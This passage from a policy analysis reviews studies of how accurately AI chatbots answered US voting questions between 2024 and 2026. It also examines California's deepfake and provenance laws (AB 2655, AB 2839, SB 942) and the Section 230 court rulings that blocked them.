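A second test, in July 2024, covered voting by people with disabilities, who face even more complicated rules. CDT (2024) gave five chatbots 77 prompts and found some shortcoming in 61% of the answers. More than a third of the answers contained incorrect information.

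### How accurate are chatbots now?

Companies have since replaced the models in both tests, and the newer ones make fewer errors. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers twice. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found none.

The zero is less impressive for Google than for ChatGPT, because partway through the second round Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which leaves little room for errors such as a wrong deadline. ChatGPT's answers were accurate but often incomplete. It left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor, and mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of all answers. The second round also covered only three states.

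The ISD study, from June 2026, is a harder test. De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models, with web search turned on, 15 practical questions for each of ten states. They chose the states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the results probably overstate the national error rate. In English, 12% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 66% for Grok 4.3 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

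Analysts again tested five of the six models through developer access. Meta offered no comparable access, so they typed the questions into its public chatbot by hand, the kind of test Meta had said in 2024 would be fairer. Meta's chatbot came last. The different procedure makes an exact ranking unreliable, but Meta can't blame this score on the API.

All six models did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, mostly because the Spanish answers omitted details such as deadlines or accepted forms of identification. Stein had said AI disinformation would particularly threaten immigrants. These results show that chatbots can give Spanish speakers worse answers even when nobody is targeting them.

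The models were much better at refuting false claims. When the researchers asked leading questions about topics such as voting machines and noncitizen voting, the models refuted the false claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They did best on well-known fraud stories that journalists had already debunked, so they may do worse on a new local rumor.

The two most recent investigations are from October 2026. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools, and found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's report on the study, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three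 voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the study through the API. The researchers said they had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

The *Washington Post* examined 3,000 voter guides that chatbots had written. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an address. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, misleadingly gives the error rate as nearly 48%, though failing to find a district is unhelpful but doesn't send anyone to the wrong race. When the chatbots did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, or in about 11% of all cases. ChatGPT also listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place. The false information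 usually came from AI-generated websites.

Researchers can't say exactly how much chatbots have improved since 2024, because each group chose its own questions and definition of an error. But in the 2026 studies of voting rules, the share of wrong or outdated answers was well below the 51% of January 2024, and the mistakes are now more often old rules than invented ones. Election officials can help by removing outdated pages from their websites, as the ISD researchers recommend, but that won't be enough everywhere. In Ohio, the models' scores ranged from 30% to 83% on the same questions, so the weaker ones were failing to use information that others could find.

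Few voters seem to rely on chatbots so far. Wilkins cites an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US voters said they had used one to look up election information. AI answers probably reach more people than that, since 60% of American adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, and they may not count this as using a chatbot.

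## What did Stein ask of platforms and AI companies, and what came of it?

Stein wanted technology companies to answer for the harm their products can do, as other companies must. On KQED, Stein listed airlines, drug companies, food producers and makers of home electronics, which all have to make sure their products are safe before selling them. Stein said nobody expects this of tech companies, so nobody had checked how social media would affect teenagers' mental health before it was released.

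The drug comparison suits social media better than deepfakes. A drug trial measures a drug's effects on the people who take it, but a voice-cloning program can work well for its users and still let one of them fake the president's voice. A safety test could check whether the program blocks the cloning of politicians' voices, but AB 2655, the California law Stein promoted in 2024, doesn't require testing.

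Stein's second argument, made when the legislature passed AB 2655, was that platforms "profit so mightily" from hosting political debate that they should take "modest steps" to protect it (Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman, *Bill to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes Passes Legislature*). In their *Sacramento Bee* op-ed, Berman and Stein called these "very minimal, basic responsibilities." Profit is a fair reason to make platforms bear some of the cost. Whether the steps are modest depends on how hard it is to recognize a fake, which became the main dispute about the bill.

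Stein also thought that self-regulation had failed, and complained on KQED that industry too often told legislators it would solve the problem itself. His colleague David Evan Harris, a CITED adviser who had worked at Facebook and Meta for almost five years, gave evidence of this at a joint legislative hearing in 2024, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Elections and Constitutional Amendments*. Harris called voluntary commitments "a joke" because they had no deadlines and nobody enforced them. Twenty companies had signed an accord on AI and elections in Munich that February, and Harris said most had already failed to keep its promises, including one to watermark AI content.

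Harris made an exception for OpenAI. Its representative, Becky Waite, had just told the hearing that the company's image generator refused to depict real people and that the company banned the use of its tools for political campaigning. But Harris said that if only one or two companies behave well, abusers will use another company's product. This argument for a law is stronger than the claim that all pledges are worthless, because it holds even when some companies keep theirs.

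### Hidden marks, and platforms that read them

On KQED, Stein proposed that AI companies embed provenance data, which records where a file came from and whether AI made it, in everything their tools produce. Stein credited the European Union with this idea. Social media companies would then have to read the data and flag fakes for their users. Stein wanted the data hidden because someone can remove a visible watermark from a fake or, more worryingly, add one to a real video so that people disbelieve it.

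The plan works only if the software adds provenance data and nobody removes it. Taking a screenshot can remove it, and someone determined to deceive can choose a program that never adds it, so a file without the data may still be fake. AB 3211, a bill from Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that CITED supported, tried to reduce this problem. Harris told the hearing that the bill would require invisible, hard-to-remove marks in authentic content as well as AI content. If most genuine recordings carried a mark, an unmarked one would at least look suspicious.

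AB 3211 did not become law, but California adopted a narrower version. SB 942, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires the makers of large generative AI systems to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. A 2025 law, AB 853, postponed that duty to August 2026 and gave large platforms until January 2027 to start showing users the provenance data they find. The two laws come close to what Stein proposed, but they do not cover text, and the platforms' duty had not begun when Californians voted in November 2026.

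### One fake video under AB 2655

Stein wanted platforms to remove the worst fakes, not just flag them. AB 2655, which CITED sponsored and Berman wrote, required platforms to do this near an election. One of the op-ed's examples was a fake recording of a county registrar of voters "caught on tape" saying that the voting machines have been hacked. Suppose someone posts a video like this on X at noon on Thursday 15 October 2026, and the courts have let the law operate. The California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024) sets out what would happen next.

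X is a "large online platform" under the act because it had at least a million California users in the past twelve months. The act also covers search engines, video sites and advertising networks of that size. X does not have to look for the video, but it must give Californians an easy way to report it. If a viewer reports it immediately, X has 36 hours, until midnight on Friday, to tell that person what it has done.

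X must remove the video if several conditions are met. The video must be digitally made or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for a real recording. It must show an elections official, such as a county registrar, saying something about the job that the official never said, and it must be likely to "falsely undermine confidence in the outcome" of a contest. X must know all this or recklessly disregard it.

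The removal rule begins 120 days before an election and normally ends on Election Day. For fakes of elections officials it continues for another 60 days, so for the November election it runs from 6 July 2026 to 2 January 2027. The extra 60 days address Stein's fear of fake evidence that the election was stolen. X would have to take the video down by noon on Sunday, 72 hours after the report, and remove any copies it later discovered. If someone posted the video outside any removal period but within six months before an election, X would only have to label it as manipulated.

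If X refused, the registrar could sue, but only after reporting the video personally. The attorney general, a district attorney or a city attorney could also sue. They would need "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could win a court order to comply but no damages. The viewer who reported the video could not sue.

### What the act left out

The act's opening findings echo Stein's scenarios, including the governor's voice falsely telling millions of people that their voting site has changed. But the act does little about that example, because a fake phone call involves no platform and a fake post probably needs only a label, since a lie about where to vote doesn't obviously undermine confidence in the outcome. Stein had thought lies about voting were more dangerous than lies about candidates, yet the act is tougher on many lies about candidates.

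The deadline is a bigger weakness. Berman and Stein warned of a single deepfake "on the eve of Election Day," but a platform that received a report on Monday evening could comply by removing the fake on Thursday, two days after the vote. The op-ed said the protections would apply to "all elections occurring in California," and mentioned local races that one or two votes can decide. The final text covers an election only if a state or federal candidate or a statewide measure is on the ballot, and it doesn't count people running for mayor or city council as candidates.

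AB 2655 also could not have protected the 2024 presidential election, which the op-ed cited in arguing for the bill. It was not an urgency bill, so it took effect in January 2025.

A companion law, AB 2839, targeted people who spread fakes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as a ban on knowingly distributing, with malice, election messages containing deceptive fakes of candidates or elections officials. Anyone who received such a fake could sue the distributor for damages, according to CalMatters. Harris said the law would apply to mailers, TV ads and robocalls, so it came closer than AB 2655 to covering the fake Biden call.

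### The argument over AB 2655

The Assembly elections committee debated an earlier draft of the bill on 10 April 2024. Harris and Leora Gershenzon, CITED's policy director, testified for it, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Elections* (2024). No testimony by Stein himself has come to light, so the arguments for the bill at the hearing come from his colleagues and Berman.

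Khara Boender of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that detection tools make mistakes, much as spam filters catch legitimate emails. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, said that scanning every post for four months before each vote would invade users' privacy. Berman had tried to address such concerns when presenting the bill, saying that it did not require perfection and that a platform that genuinely didn't know a post was fake had no obligation.

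Berman's account describes the final act well but was only partly true of the draft. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024) shows that as late as June the bill required a platform to act if it "should know" that a post was fake, and to use the best available tools to find out. The final text dropped that test and made the duty depend on a user's report. So CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, was exaggerating in September when it said in *Coalition Seeks Veto of Election Disinformation Bill Based on Incorrect Assumptions* (2024) that the bill assumes platforms "definitively know" what is fake.

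Handling the reports would still take a lot of work. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) says the company received 224 million user reports worldwide, on all subjects, in the first half of 2024. The trial judge counted at least 866 people in the 2026 election cycle whose words a platform might have to check. The registrar's video is an easy case because the registrar can deny having said it, but a clip of a little-known candidate at an unrecorded meeting would be much harder.

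Boender's second objection was that platforms afraid of lawsuits would remove satire along with deception. Common Cause answered that the bill did not touch anything obviously fake, jokey or satirical, and the final text does exempt satire and parody. But people disagree about what is obvious. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan," posted a fake advertisement, with the word "parody" in its title, in which an AI version of Kamala Harris's voice calls her a "diversity hire." Newsom said the video should be illegal, and later said he had signed a bill to make it so. When the judge asked the state's lawyers whether it was "materially deceptive" under AB 2839, whose definition of the term is almost identical to this bill's, they said only that it could be argued either way.

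If the state's own lawyers can't decide, a content moderator with 72 hours to decide will probably delete the video. The act also encourages deletion because officials and candidates can sue a platform for leaving a fake up but not for removing a joke. Berman pointed out that there were no fines, which weakens this incentive a little, but a platform would still have to pay its lawyers.

Rosenberg's strongest complaint was that AB 2655 made a technology company "judge, jury and executioner" of political speech. She preferred a separate bill on AI in political ads, under which a judge would decide. Gershenzon had already testified that AB 2655 covered only demonstrably false content, saying "It either happened or it didn't happen." When Assemblymember Bill Essayli asked about an AI-written ad claiming he supported insurrection, Gershenzon said the claim was too vague to be demonstrably false,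 but that a fake picture of him entering the Capitol with a pitchfork on January 6 would count.

This is a sensible line, and it removes many worries about companies ruling on opinions. But under the act, platforms must also judge whether a fake is likely to harm a candidate's prospects or undermine confidence in a result. That requires predicting how voters will react, which a platform can't do by checking whether something happened.

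Harris, and later Berman and Stein in their op-ed, argued that platforms could manage all this because they already remove child sexual abuse material. Boender replied that platforms find this material by comparing uploads with databases of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known images, and a new deepfake isn't in any database. Boender is right about the first copy of a fake, but once a platform has identified the registrar's video, it can use the same method to find exact copies. Berman and Stein also wrote that platforms are "already required to review" posts for abuse material, but federal law only requires platforms to report what they find, not to search for it.

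### Why the courts stopped both laws

The biggest obstacle was Section 230, which Stein had described before AB 2655 existed. Under it, an online service shall not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. Stein explained on KQED that if a user posts bomb-making instructions on a blogging site, the user is responsible, not the site. States could encourage platforms to moderate disinformation, Stein said, "but you can't hold them accountable." Eight months later, Stein was promoting a law meant to hold them accountable. The op-ed argued that the law respected the First Amendment but did not mention Section 230, although the Senate Judiciary Committee had warned that a challenge on that ground was likely.

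X and the video platform Rumble brought that challenge, and on 5 August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled for them. Section 230 blocks a claim if the defendant is an online service, the material came from someone else, and the claim treats the service as a publisher. Only the last condition was in dispute. Mendez reasoned that publishers decide whether to take material down, and that adding a label is similar to editing. He found that Section 230 also blocked the duty to handle reports, because that duty existed to support the removal and labeling duties. Mendez also relied on a second part of Section 230, which protects companies that give users tools for restricting objectionable material.

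The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing any part of the act against X and Rumble. The ruling did not cover other platforms, but California then agreed not to enforce the act against any service that Section 230 protects, so there is almost no one left to enforce it against.

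California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argues that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it gives them no choice about removing the content it covers. X replies that Section 230 was meant to prevent exactly this kind of government order about what to publish. X's argument is stronger, because on California's theory a state could avoid Section 230 by making its orders strict enough. X's brief also cites a 2025 decision in which the Ninth Circuit applied Section 230 to some claims under federal child pornography laws, so the op-ed's comparison with abuse material seems unlikely to help in court.

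The appeal was pending in March 2026, when X's law firm, Cahill (2026), counted eleven outside briefs against the act. No decision has been reported since.

AB 2839 was less exposed to Section 230 because it punished the people who spread fakes, but it was vulnerable under the First Amendment. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually survives only if the state has a compelling reason and has drawn the law narrowly. Berman and Stein said that AB 2655 passed this test. Aaron Terr of FIRE, a free speech group, disagreed in *FIRE statement on California’s Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act*, objecting that the law would block content about politicians that wasn't defamatory. Mendez never decided the question for AB 2655, because Section 230 was enough to resolve the challenge to it. But he struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds at the end of August 2025. The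 Washington Times (2025) reported that Kohls, the satirical site Babylon Bee and the blogger Kelly Chang Rickert had brought the case.

Other states have the same problem. In September 2026 a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking that state's deepfake law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The same month, Shapanka found no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states (*What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*).

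Stein's proposal to make AI companies mark what their software produces now looks safer in court than his proposal to make platforms flag fakes. Marking its own output doesn't make a company responsible for a stranger's post, though the company could still object on First Amendment grounds that the state was forcing it to speak. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Mendez that labeling resembles editing, platforms could make the same argument against AB 853.

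### When the company's own chatbot is wrong

Section 230 protects a service from liability for information that "another" provider supplies, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. X's own software, Grok, generated the statement that Harris had missed ballot deadlines, so X would have a harder time attributing it to another provider than it would with a user's post.

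X could reply that a user asked the question and that the answer drew on other people's posts. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell treats it as an open question whether features that add to users' content or generate something new could lose Section 230's protection. In August 2026, in a case about harmful social media design, the Ninth Circuit found that it had no jurisdiction over Meta's appeal and left the main Section 230 question undecided, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

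Users chose to post the screenshots of Grok's answer, so X can say that it merely hosted them, even though its own product wrote the false claim.

Without Section 230, a company would lose a defense, but anyone suing it would still have to show that the chatbot's answer broke a law. AB 2655 would rarely apply. Its definition of deceptive content mentions "the output of chatbots," but covers only audio or visual media that could pass for a real recording, which excludes a typed answer that gives the wrong deadline.
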